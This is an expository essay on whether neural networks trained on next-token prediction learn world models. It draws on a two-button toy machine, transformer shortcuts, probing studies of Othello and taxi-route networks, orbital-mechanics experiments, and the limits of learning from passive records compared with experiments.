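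Low log loss is still informative, because a predictor that merges two predictive states can't make up the added loss elsewhere. In the two-button machine, confusing $d = 1$ with $d = -1$ adds 0.32 bits to the expected loss at each affected Hold if the two are equally likely. So if a predictor's average loss is within 0.001 bits of the minimum, the confusion can affect at most 0.3% of its predictions. The guesser does well at cumulative Connect-4 because full columns are so rare. With six rows, its errors would be obvious. A low loss therefore guarantees that a predictor makes the distinctions that often make a large difference in the data, but not that it makes the others.

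### Looking things up instead of tracking them

A predictor might also avoid summarising the past. The complete history is itself a sufficient summary, so a table that listed every possible history with the correct probabilities for the next output would predict perfectly. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far, and that saying the program has a model of the game would be unhelpful. A similar table of legal moves would recover tic-tac-toe in the sense of Vafa and colleagues, whose definition concerns only a predictor's output. The necessity proof applies to the table too, but trivially, since anyone who has the complete history can work out the predictive state from it.

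Tic-tac-toe has fewer than a million sequences of moves, which is why the table is practical. Each press of the two-button machine has four possible results (either button, with the lamp lit or dark), so there are $4^t$ histories after $t$ presses. That is about a million after ten presses and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ after fifty, when the number $d$ still has only 101 possible values. A table built from a million runs of fifty presses would be almost entirely empty, and an empty row gives no prediction. To fill that row, a learner has to treat the new history like some earlier ones, and it will make errors unless it distinguishes histories that aren't equivalent, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

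Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, differ from both tables and recursive predictors. At each step they can look back over the whole input, using a fixed number of processing layers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this access to the whole input removes any inherent pressure to compress the history. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, a transformer could have the same final activations after the digits 1, 0 as after 0, 1, because in both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If another 0 arrives, the transformer can reread the earlier digits to work out what must follow, which a recursive predictor cannot do.

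A transformer can also follow a history with far fewer layers than the history has steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a way to follow a finite automaton through $T$ steps using a number of layers that grows more slowly than $T$. It proves that a shortcut always exists with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. Each token corresponds to a function from old states to new ones. The network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which covers 128 steps in seven rounds. If the automaton breaks down into counters and resettable memories, the number of layers need not grow with $T$. For example, a single layer can find whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s (its parity) by counting them all at once and checking the total. A transformer could find $d$ for the two-button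 machine in a similar way, by locating the last Reset and adding up the readings from there.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 tokens. For each automaton, the best network reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences. Memorisation cannot explain this, because each network trained on at most a million sequences, and even an alphabet of two tokens has about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of that length.

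The transformers were less reliable on sequences unlike those in training. In the parity task, 0 and 1 were equally likely during training, so nearly every sequence contained between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy fell when the number of 1s was unusual, and also when sequences were longer than in training. A recurrent network, which updates its internal state one token at a time, made no errors in either case. Liu and colleagues suspect that the transformers count the 1s and have in effect memorised which totals are even. Totals of 20 and 48 are both even, so they belong to the same predictive state. The necessity proof allows a predictor to represent them differently, but a learner that does so has to learn about each total separately.

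The shortcuts only partly support the sceptics' argument. The results show that a network can work out the state from scratch each time instead of carrying it forward. They don't show that it can predict without the state, because most of these networks learned from examples labelled with the correct state. The pairwise method even represents what each token does to every state, so it is an odd example of prediction without a model. The parity count is a better example, since its accuracy depends on whether the training examples included the right totals.

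Changes to training can also remove the difference. Liu and colleagues had transformers write out the intermediate states and favour recent tokens, and these networks learned the step-by-step solution and generalised to longer sequences. Teoh and colleagues add a second training target, which is that a small auxiliary model should be able to predict the network's next final activations from its current ones and the next token. They prove that if the network meets both targets exactly, its activations are a sufficient summary of the history. The second target in effect makes the network recursive, so the argument about recursive predictors applies to it.

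### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Even a perfect predictor may be unable to identify the mechanism behind the outputs it predicts. The two-button machine, for example, has an observationally equivalent twin with a counter in place of the hidden bit. The difference would matter if a technician fitted a lamp that never made errors. In the original machine, the new lamp would always show the bit. In the twin, the counter sets the lamp's probabilities directly, so the readings would stay as random as before. A predictor trained on the record has no basis for choosing between these two outcomes.

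Teoh and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the solar system, which accurately predicted positions in the sky but sometimes placed the Moon twice as close as at other times. A Moon at half the distance would look twice as wide, so a record of the Moon's apparent size could have exposed the error, while a record of positions did not. Whether two mechanisms are equivalent therefore depends on what the record contains.

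This objection limits the proof's conclusion without overturning it. As long as the actor has only the two buttons, both machines have the same predictive states, and a predictor that tracks them still has a world model in the strict sense. It lacks knowledge of what lies behind those states. Simplicity might favour the hidden bit over the counter, but that preference would have to come from the learner or its designers. (Worlds that differ only under a button nobody has pressed raise a further problem, because there the record fails to settle the predictions themselves.)

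### A world that hides its state

A world can also follow simple rules and still be unpredictable to any practical learner. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long stream of bits that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though much of cryptography assumes that they do. A machine could have a hidden state consisting of a 256-bit seed and a position in the stream. Each press would light the lamp if the next bit is 1 and leave it dark if the bit is 0.

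An observer with unlimited computing power could begin by giving equal probability to all $2^{256}$ seeds, then discard those whose output didn't match the lamp. Because this observer gives the actual stream a probability of at least $2^{-256}$ from the start, its total log loss never exceeds 256 bits, however long the run. A feasible predictor that always answers 1/2 has a log loss of a million bits over a million presses, and no feasible predictor can do noticeably better. If one could, it could be used to tell the stream from coin tosses, which by assumption no feasible computation can do.

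The necessity proof still holds here, since a perfect predictor would have to track its position in the stream of a particular seed. But the best feasible predictor tracks nothing, even though the hidden state would fit in a few dozen bytes. So training on prediction, however extensive, will not always uncover the hidden state of a simple world.

A feasible predictor of a pseudorandom generator has the same loss as someone who knows nothing about the machine, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that predictive success depends on tracking the state. Cryptographers design these generators to conceal their seeds, whereas the output of most worlds reveals partial information about their states. Liu and colleagues note that problems related to finding their shortcuts are extremely hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training found good solutions for all 19 automata they tried. Worst-case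 difficulty is therefore a poor guide to what a network will learn from less adversarial data.

### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides can accept the proof that perfect prediction requires a world model, because it applies only to predictors that are exactly right after every possible history. A trained network is roughly right after the kinds of history in its data. Experiments are needed to find out what such a network contains, and the answer may differ from one network to another.

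A network with a trillion parameters could not hold a separate entry for each of the $10^{30}$ histories of fifty presses, so it has to group histories somehow, but it has room for millions of local rules. Which groupings predict well enough depends on the data. For example, ignoring the Reset button would raise the loss more if Resets were frequent than if they were rare. The same type of network can also learn to count 1s or to update the parity one step at a time, depending on what its designers train it to produce. A network that tracks the state and one that uses many local rules can both have a low loss on familiar histories, so to tell them apart researchers have to examine their activations or test them on histories unlike those in their training data.

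## What has been found inside trained predictors

Researchers have looked for hidden state in trained networks since the early 2020s, mostly in small worlds where they know what the state is. They can read a network's activations, change them, or compare its outputs after carefully chosen histories. These methods test different things, and some studies appear to conflict because researchers found a world model with one method but not with another.

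### Probes, interventions and behavioural tests

A researcher could test whether a network that has learned to predict the two-button machine tracks the bit. She would record the network's activations after thousands of histories and fit a linear function, called a probe, that estimates the ideal observer's belief $b$ from them. Researchers usually report the probe's quality as an R², the share of the variation in $b$ that it accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and at 0 the probe does no better than always guessing the average. The researcher has to test the probe on histories not used to fit it. She should also repeat the procedure on an untrained network, because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input.

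A successful probe shows that the belief is easy to read from the network's activations, but the network might not use it. To test this, a researcher can give the network a history with $d = 2$ and change the part of the activations that the probe reads to the values it would have at $d = -2$. If the network uses the belief correctly in its predictions, the probability of a lit lamp after Hold should fall from 0.89 to 0.11.

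A behavioural test examines a network's predictions and ignores its activations. For example, the network should give the same predictions after one lit reading as after two lit readings and a dark one, both for the next press and for every longer sequence of presses. This checks the distinctions the network makes without assuming how it stores them. But it covers only the histories and continuations tested, and passing doesn't show how the network arrived at its predictions.

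### The Othello board

The network whose local rules Mitchell described is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and his co-authors trained. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) summarises the evidence that it represents the board. Probes could read the contents of the squares from its activations. When researchers altered the activations to flip a disc in this representation, the network's predicted moves reliably changed too. A later study of a chess network had similar results with both methods.

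These experiments favour the view that prediction can produce a representation of the state, since nobody had shown the network a board. They also exposed a weakness of probes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Neel Nanda and his co-authors got different results from probes for two descriptions of the same board, one standard and one with the colours swapped according to whose turn it was. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but a linear function cannot make a swap that depends on the turn. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong description of the state.

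### Belief states in small transformers

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but the worlds Shai and colleagues used in 2024 are noisy, so even an ideal observer has only a belief about the state.

One of them, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. An ideal observer's belief moves as letters arrive, and the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern with structure at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear function from its 64 final activations to the ideal beliefs. The function's outputs, plotted in the triangle, closely resembled the fractal.

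They checked that the method had not created the pattern. A function fitted to 20% of the histories did about as well on the other 80%. The pattern was missing at the start of training and appeared gradually. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, so that the target was still a fractal but no longer matched the input, the fitted function put every point near the middle of the triangle.

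Mess3 alone would still be weak evidence. In this process, different beliefs give different next-letter probabilities, so a network that gets those probabilities right must contain something much like the belief. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the task largely determined the result.

The other world, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's activations for each pair of belief states. The distances between the beliefs explained most of the variation in these distances (R² = 0.95), and the distances between the next-bit predictions explained much less (R² = 0.31). So the network represented differences between beliefs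 that didn't affect its next prediction.

The activations of all the layers together contained the belief states, but the final layer alone did not. The final layer only has to produce the next prediction, since later positions can use the activations of earlier layers. The transformer had therefore computed the whole belief state, although the sceptics are right that a transformer need not carry all of it to its output.

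Later experiments added interventions. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on the joint record of two artificial agents that respond to each other's actions. Linear probes recovered the ideal belief about each agent's internal state, with an R² of at least 0.992 by the end of training. They then replaced the belief about one agent in the network's activations with a belief from a different record, and scored the new predictions. A score of 0 meant that the change had no effect, and a score of 1 meant that the predictions fitted the inserted belief as well as the network's normal predictions fit its own beliefs. The average was about 0.98. Inserting a mixture of the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorising particular cases. These interventions did not work well for some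 other processes.

The same study found that transformers can also learn how a world divides into parts. In a version of the game of telephone, $N$ agents pass messages around a ring. A joint belief about all of them takes $9^N - 1$ numbers to describe, but separate beliefs about each take only $8N$. For five agents, that is 59,048 numbers compared with 40. The number of independent directions in the network's activations closely matched the number needed for separate beliefs. Hiding one agent's actions from the record can make such a division impossible. In another example, with two agents, an ideal observer needed 8 numbers when it saw both agents but about 22 when it saw only one. The networks' activations also spread over more dimensions when one agent was hidden.

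A network tested on the process it trained on may have memorised the right belief for each kind of history. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested this possibility with 45 networks of 4,051 parameters each. Their data are groups of three symbols in random order: a cause, which is plus or minus with equal probability, and two effects, each matching the cause with a fixed probability. The three kinds of group each have their own symbols and matching probability (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). For one kind, training never included predicting the cause after both effects.

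The correct answer in the missing case follows from Bayes' rule, as with two readings of the lamp. If the probability of a match is 0.8, each effect multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so two effects that agree give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, and two that disagree give 0.5. The networks' errors were about ten times larger in the missing cases than overall, but far smaller than those of a random baseline. Changing the belief inside the networks also shifted their predictions as Bayes' rule requires. A table of memorised answers would have no entry for a case outside its training, so these results are evidence that the networks had learned a rule for combining evidence and could apply it to unfamiliar symbols.

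### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The sceptics' best-known evidence also dates from 2024. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each record gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as north or east. They trained transformers to predict the next direction on one of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths under simulated traffic, or random walks.

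The network trained on shortest paths was good at its job. On trips between new pairs of places, 97% of the routes it produced were the true shortest path. Its preferred next turn was nearly always legal, and a linear probe found the current intersection in its activations 91% of the time. (The figure for an untrained network was 10%.)

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated two routes alike if they led to the same intersection and had the same destination. They had a network produce up to 30 continuations after one route, then checked the probability it gave each turn in them after the other route. A probability below 0.01 for any turn counted as a failure. Their second test, which the guesser at cumulative Connect-4 fails, checked whether the networks could tell different states apart by continuations that are legal from only one of them.

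| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

So a probe could find the right intersection in a network's activations even though the network usually behaved differently depending on the route taken there. The activations evidently contained other information about the route, which affected the predictions. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-walk network treated every pair of equivalent routes alike, but when they compared longer continuations, it failed to do so half the time.

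The low scores are partly due to the strictness of the test. One failed continuation in 30 is enough to fail, and a probability that falls from 0.011 to 0.009 counts as much as one that falls from 0.9 to zero. The test routes were random walks, which a network trained on shortest paths would rarely have encountered. Its score of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence of how it represents ordinary trips.

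The practical consequences were nevertheless serious. Vafa and colleagues had the networks generate routes, but at each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
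| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The records of shortest paths average about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means that at most a third of the routes contain one. Since 31% of the routes failed, the network seems to have recovered from very few of its detours.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were more than random errors on top of an accurate map.

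The random-walk network trained on more varied routes, but it was also about 17 times larger than the shortest-path network and had about 39 times as much data. The network trained on simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had about 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, yet it was no better than the shortest-path network at recognising equivalent routes. Variety therefore seems to matter more here than network size or the amount of training data.

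Othello shows the same contrast. Li and colleagues had trained one network on championship games and another on synthetic games. Both predicted legal moves and did well when probed for the state of the board. But Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks gave the same continuations to different openings that reach the same board, and the synthetic-game network scored 0.98 while the championship network scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' own choices, 97% of the synthetic-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

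Othello-GPT is good evidence that next-move prediction can produce a coherent model of the board, since the network trained on synthetic games learned one, but also that it can fail to, since the network trained on championship games did not. None of these failures contradicts the necessity proof, because the networks that failed did not predict correctly after every legal history.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

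Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied what a network carries over from prediction to new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, including in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small amount of new data to output the force on each planet.

Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two bodies' masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different laws. One of them made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the outputs of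 a model that had been given the true masses, distances and velocities.

This comparison was harder for the network than it may appear, because the planets' positions contain almost no information about their masses. If a planet is tiny beside its sun, its own mass cancels out of the equation for its path, and the simulated planets did not affect one another. Even a perfect predictor could not learn a planet's mass from the record, just as it could not learn about the disconnected wheel in the two-button machine. But this explains only part of the failure, because three of the five formulas do not contain the distance $r$, which follows directly from the positions in the input.

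Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They trained networks on small sets of games, each labeled 0 or 1 by an arbitrary rule that depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should then have given the same label to any two games that reached the same board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves scored 0.70 on this test, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. The networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When trained to output the whole board, they often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. This would be expected if next-move prediction mostly rewards the distinctions that matter at the next move.

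The type of network also mattered. In a simpler world, where a token moves back and forth among five positions, all four types of network that update a state step by step were better than the transformer at treating equivalent histories alike, scoring 0.57 to 0.78 against its 0.48. This would be expected, since those four are recursive predictors and a transformer is not.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied with an explanation of the orbital failure and a way to repair it. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals had no more in common than distant ones, and the network had to learn their order from the data. Liu and colleagues probed the vectors that represent these tokens in the published network and found an R² of only 0.86 for each coordinate.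 On this evidence the network saw a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds, which is a poor basis for working out distances and forces. (It predicted positions very accurately all the same, so it may have stored them in some way that a linear probe misses.)

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. They added noise to the inputs during training, because small errors would otherwise build up when a network continues from its own predictions. These networks learned coherent models, but which model depended on how many past positions they received as input. A network given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. A network given only the most recent positions represented forces, as in Isaac Newton's theory.

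For prediction, the two models are equivalent. If the sun's mass is fixed, as it was in these simulations, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and the ellipse, the place and the direction of travel determine the velocity. Both descriptions therefore specify the same predictive state. The necessity proof shows that a perfect predictor must have one or the other, or something that determines them, but it gives no reason to expect forces. Liu and colleagues got forces by restricting what the network could see, a design choice that the data did not require.

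The first orbital study is therefore better evidence against the claim that prediction reveals mechanisms than against the claim that prediction requires tracking state. Even after the repair, its result is discouraging for people who hope that networks will discover new scientific laws, because they usually want the mechanism.

### Training that rewards a compact state

Several groups have tried to supply the pressure that next-token prediction seems to lack. One approach trains the network to predict several tokens at once. Another, which Teoh and colleagues call next-latent prediction, also trains the network to predict its own next activations.

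Teoh and colleagues repeated the taxi experiment with random walks and a 75% chance of a detour at each turn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* repeated it with shortest paths and a 1% chance of a detour. That paper tested plain multi-token prediction and a version that also ties each longer-range prediction to the activations the network will have when it reaches that position.

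| Training routes | What the network learned to predict | Same state treated alike | Routes still valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Next turn | 0.65 | 85% |
| Random walks | Next eight turns | 0.64 | 95% |
| Random walks | Next eight turns, jointly | 0.32 | 87% |
| Random walks | Next turn and next activations | 0.71 | 95% |
| Shortest paths | Next turn | 0.11 | 69% |
| Shortest paths | Next eight turns | 0.11 | 72% |
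| Shortest paths | Next eight turns, tied to activations | 0.14 | 73% |

The new objectives mostly help, but modestly. On random walks, longer training with the ordinary objective may have helped more. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data, where the original study made one, and their network that predicted just the next turn scored 0.65 on equivalent routes, against 0.50 in the original study. The comparison is rough because the set-ups were not identical. On shortest paths, the score was still only 0.11 after thirty passes.

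Multi-token prediction can also introduce errors. *Toward Consistent World Models* shows how in a world with just two paths, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. A simple linear model trained to predict one step ahead learned only the steps that occur. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it favoured the step from A to D, which never occurs, because C and D both lead to E. In networks trained on small street maps, the probability of such illegal shortcuts rose from about 2 to 13 in 100,000 as the number of predicted tokens increased from one to four. Tying the predictions to later activations reduced it to 8 in 100,000.

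Results from the same networks are a reason for caution about probes. On the taxi routes, a probe of the version tied to later activations identified the location correctly 97% of the time, and that version's activations after equivalent routes were much more alike than the ordinary network's. Its predictions still differed after most pairs of equivalent routes. Either the remaining differences in the activations had a large effect on the predictions, or the test for counting two predictions as the same was too strict. An intervention that removed those differences could show which explanation is right.

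Next-latent prediction has some advantages beyond the taxi data. Teoh and colleagues trained networks on simple children's stories, then used linear probes to predict words up to 20 tokens ahead from a single set of activations. Probes on the next-latent network were the most accurate at long range, and the network predicted the next token as well as an ordinary one did. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, next-latent prediction raised accuracy from 33% to 58%. But a network that predicted eight tokens at once reached 57%, so predicting further ahead may explain most of the gain.

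### Large models and natural data

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers trained a small network on one narrow world and knew the true state in advance. Whether the results carry over to large language models is uncertain. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight large language models seating puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. The researchers then gave it pairs of clue lists that left the same seatings possible, and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on treating the two lists alike. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the test would have to be repeated to find out how current models perform.

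Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a web page. Researchers need correct labels to fit a probe, and they need to know which histories are equivalent before they can test them. Ehrlich and colleagues regard finding beliefs without such labels as the pivotal next step. One candidate method is to search a network's activations for a large set of recurring patterns and then work out what they represent.

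Natural data contain many small worlds whose state is known, such as chess games, computer programs and street directions. In a better test of the dispute, researchers would use a probe to find how a general-purpose model represents the state of one such world, overwrite that representation, and check many different predictions that depend on it. For a program, they might change the represented value of a variable and check what the model predicts the program will print, which branch it will take, and whether a later division will fail. If one internal state drives all these predictions, they should change together, but if the model relies on separate local rules, some should still fit the old value.

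The answer could well be yes for chess and no for street directions, or yes for common openings and no for strange ones. The researchers would have to repeat the test on histories ranging from common to rare, using a predictor whose training data they can search. Otherwise they could not tell whether it succeeded because it had a general model of the world or because it had seen nearly the same history before.

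## What a passive observer cannot learn about actions that are never taken

In the plan of his *Great Instauration*, Francis Bacon argued for experiments by distinguishing nature left to itself from nature forced out of its usual course by human skill. The philosopher Ian Hacking revived the idea in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He complained that philosophers of science had written a lot about theories but very little about what experimenters do, which is often to produce phenomena that would not otherwise occur. One of his examples is the Hall effect, a voltage that appears across a conductor carrying a current through a magnetic field. Edwin Hall discovered it in 1879 with apparatus designed for the purpose, and Hacking held that the effect does not exist in a pure form outside such apparatus.

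Hacking was mainly arguing about which of the things that theories describe are real, but his point about phenomena also applies to learning from records. A record contains only what happened while someone was recording. If nobody took the relevant action, a learner who depends on the record has no examples of its effects to learn from.

### An operator who only presses Reset

Suppose the operator of the two-button machine only presses Reset. A passive observer who always predicts 1/2 then has the lowest possible log loss, one bit per press. In a double-reset machine, Hold also tosses a new coin. Both machines give the same probability to every record this operator could produce, so an observer who initially thinks the two machines equally likely will still think so after a million presses.

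An experimenter can find out by pressing Reset and then Hold. In the original machine the bit stays the same, so the two readings agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. In the double-reset machine they agree with probability 0.5. Each agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the original machine by $0.82/0.5 = 1.64$, and each disagreement multiplies them by $0.18/0.5 = 0.36$. If the machine really does keep the bit, the average gain per trial is

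$$0.82 \log_2 1.64 + 0.18 \log_2 0.36 = 0.32 \text{ bits}.$$

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits, so an experimenter who starts from even odds needs about 21 trials, or 42 presses. (It would be quicker to press Hold over and over, because each reading would then bear on the same bit as all the earlier ones. About 15 presses would be enough.)

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives the general result. If an action has probability zero in the record, two worlds can agree on everything in the record and still differ in what that action would do. This holds even without confounding, a separate problem in which something unrecorded influences the action. Yu also constructs a family of two-action worlds in which any learner restricted to the record must do worse than the best policy in at least one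 world. Unlimited data of the same kind would not help, but a single informative experiment can be enough to find the best action.

The observer is limited more by the operator's habits than by being passive. If the operator pressed Hold at random once in a thousand presses, the observer would see about 21 useful trials in 21,000 presses and could reach the same conclusion as the experimenter. An experimenter interested only in Reset would learn nothing about Hold. What either can learn depends on coverage, the extent to which the record contains the actions and situations one later asks about. Experimenters have an advantage because they can choose their coverage.

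### A model of the world, of the actor, or of both

The record of the Reset-only operator has one predictive state, because every history leads to the same predictions about what comes next. The machine still has infinitely many, because its predictive states must also account for what would happen if Hold were pressed. A predictor trained on the record only has to be right about sequences that occur in it.

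Baltieri and colleagues study this difference with an example in which a simple controller operates the two-button machine. The controller presses Reset and then Hold. If the lamp is lit after that Hold, it presses Hold once more before going back to Reset, and if the lamp is dark, it goes back to Reset at once. A model of the machine, which must predict the lamp under any sequence of presses, still needs infinitely many predictive states. A model of the controller, which must predict the presses under any sequence of lamp readings, needs three. A model of their joint behaviour needs five:

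| What has happened in the current cycle | Next button | Belief that the bit is 1 | Probability of a lit lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Reset | irrelevant | 0.50 |
| Reset, lit | Hold | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Reset, dark | Hold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Reset, lit; Hold, lit | Hold | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Reset, dark; Hold, lit | Hold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The joint model is small because the controller never presses Hold more than twice in a row, so it never gets a long run of evidence about the same bit. The model also leaves out $d$, the number of lit readings minus dark ones since the last Reset, at the start of each cycle. At that point $d$ can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 3, and if someone else took over and pressed Hold, the lamp would light with probability 0.11, 0.18, 0.50, 0.82 or 0.90 respectively. But the controller always presses Reset there, so a predictor of the record can discard $d$ without any loss.

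Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint predictive state always determines the right predictions for actions that the actor might take next, and how the state changes afterwards. To complete the model, they add an error signal to stand for the result of any action that the actor would never take at that point. In the example, the resulting restricted model of the machine has six states: the five in the table and one that the model enters after an error and never leaves.

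The necessity proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor trained on recorded behaviour has a world model in the strict sense. A recursive predictor that is perfect on the controller's record must keep track of the five joint states, but it need not represent what the machine would do if someone else pressed the buttons. Researchers who find a clear internal state in a trained network still have to ask whether it belongs to a model of the world, of the actor or of the two together. This difference may also help explain why taxi networks trained on random walks handled detours better than those trained on shortest paths.

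A record can include every button and still leave the machine's rules uncertain. The controller presses both buttons often, but its record fits a machine in which a third Hold in a row always tosses a new coin. Someone would have to press Hold three times in a row to rule that machine out. Experimenters face the same limit, because someone who has tried a hundred Holds in a row cannot exclude a machine that tosses a new coin at the hundred-and-first. No learner can try every sequence, so experimenters too must assume at some point that the world's rules are simple, but they can test that assumption wherever they most doubt it.

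### Predictors that ignore the action

A predictor can receive the action as an input and still not use it. In the controller's record, the earlier presses and readings completely determine the next button, so a predictor could achieve the lowest possible log loss without using that button.

Occasional exceptions change this only slightly. Suppose that at 5% of cycle starts the controller misfires and presses Hold, and consider a cycle start at which $d = 3$. The lamp will light with probability 0.5 after Reset and 0.90 after Hold. A predictor that ignores the button must give the same probability in both cases, and its best choice is 0.52. Its average log loss is then about 0.025 bits per press higher than that of a predictor that uses the button. If misfires happen 1% of the time, the difference is about 0.005 bits. Training on such a record therefore does very little to make a predictor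 use the button, even though ignoring it makes the prediction after a misfire badly wrong.

Yu shows that, in general, this loss equals the mutual information between the action and the outcome given the history, which is the average number of bits that knowing the action would save. The loss depends on how often the tester chooses each action. In the example, it would be 0.15 bits if the tester chose the button by flipping a fair coin, about six times the loss on the record with 5% misfires. A predictor can therefore do well on average on a record of habitual behaviour but much worse in a test that varies the actions.

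Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe how this could happen to models of simulated robots and other agents that learn from expert demonstrations. Let $s$ be the present situation, $s'$ the next one, and $\pi(a' \mid s)$ the probability that the expert takes action $a'$ in situation $s$. For a finite set of actions, the degenerate solution is

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) \approx \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a').$$

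The action $a$ appears on the left side of the equation but not on the right, so whatever action the model receives as input, it has learned to predict what usually happens after an expert has been in situation $s$.

Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this in four simulated environments. In one, Push-T, an agent must push a T-shaped block to a target, and experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it. The researchers kept the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with various others, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the goal tightly constrained the experts' behaviour. The researchers caution that low sensitivity does not necessarily mean a prediction is wrong, because actions may have less effect in some of those regions.

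A model trained on Push-T did badly when given a new goal, Avoid-T, where the agent has to steer around the block, even though each position and movement in Avoid-T was familiar from Push-T. Ignoring the action cannot fully explain this failure, because models that received the true positions instead of images could still plan successfully in Avoid-T. But even these models had much larger prediction errors, often by a factor of ten to a thousand, on new tasks that required precise contact with objects. Seeing each action and each situation in training was not enough when they were combined in new ways.

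For a more direct test, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, slightly altered an action in a simulator and compared the resulting change in outcome over five steps with the change a model predicted. They retrained an existing model's next-state predictor on three datasets of 100,000 interactions each: expert demonstrations, the same kind of demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and a uniform sweep of the workspace. The models trained on the two kinds of demonstration predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise predicted the effects of altered actions better, by about 16% in a cube-pushing task and about 48% in a peg-insertion task.

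These are early results from two simulated tasks, but they fit the coverage argument well. The two models scored almost the same on a usual measure of accuracy, and the difference between them appeared when the researchers varied the action. The learner did not have to choose any actions itself, because it was enough that someone had added noise to them. The uniform sweep produced the worst model on both measures, and Gaggar and colleagues suggest that its data were spread too thinly. When data are limited, it can be better to vary the actions around useful behaviour than to try all actions equally.

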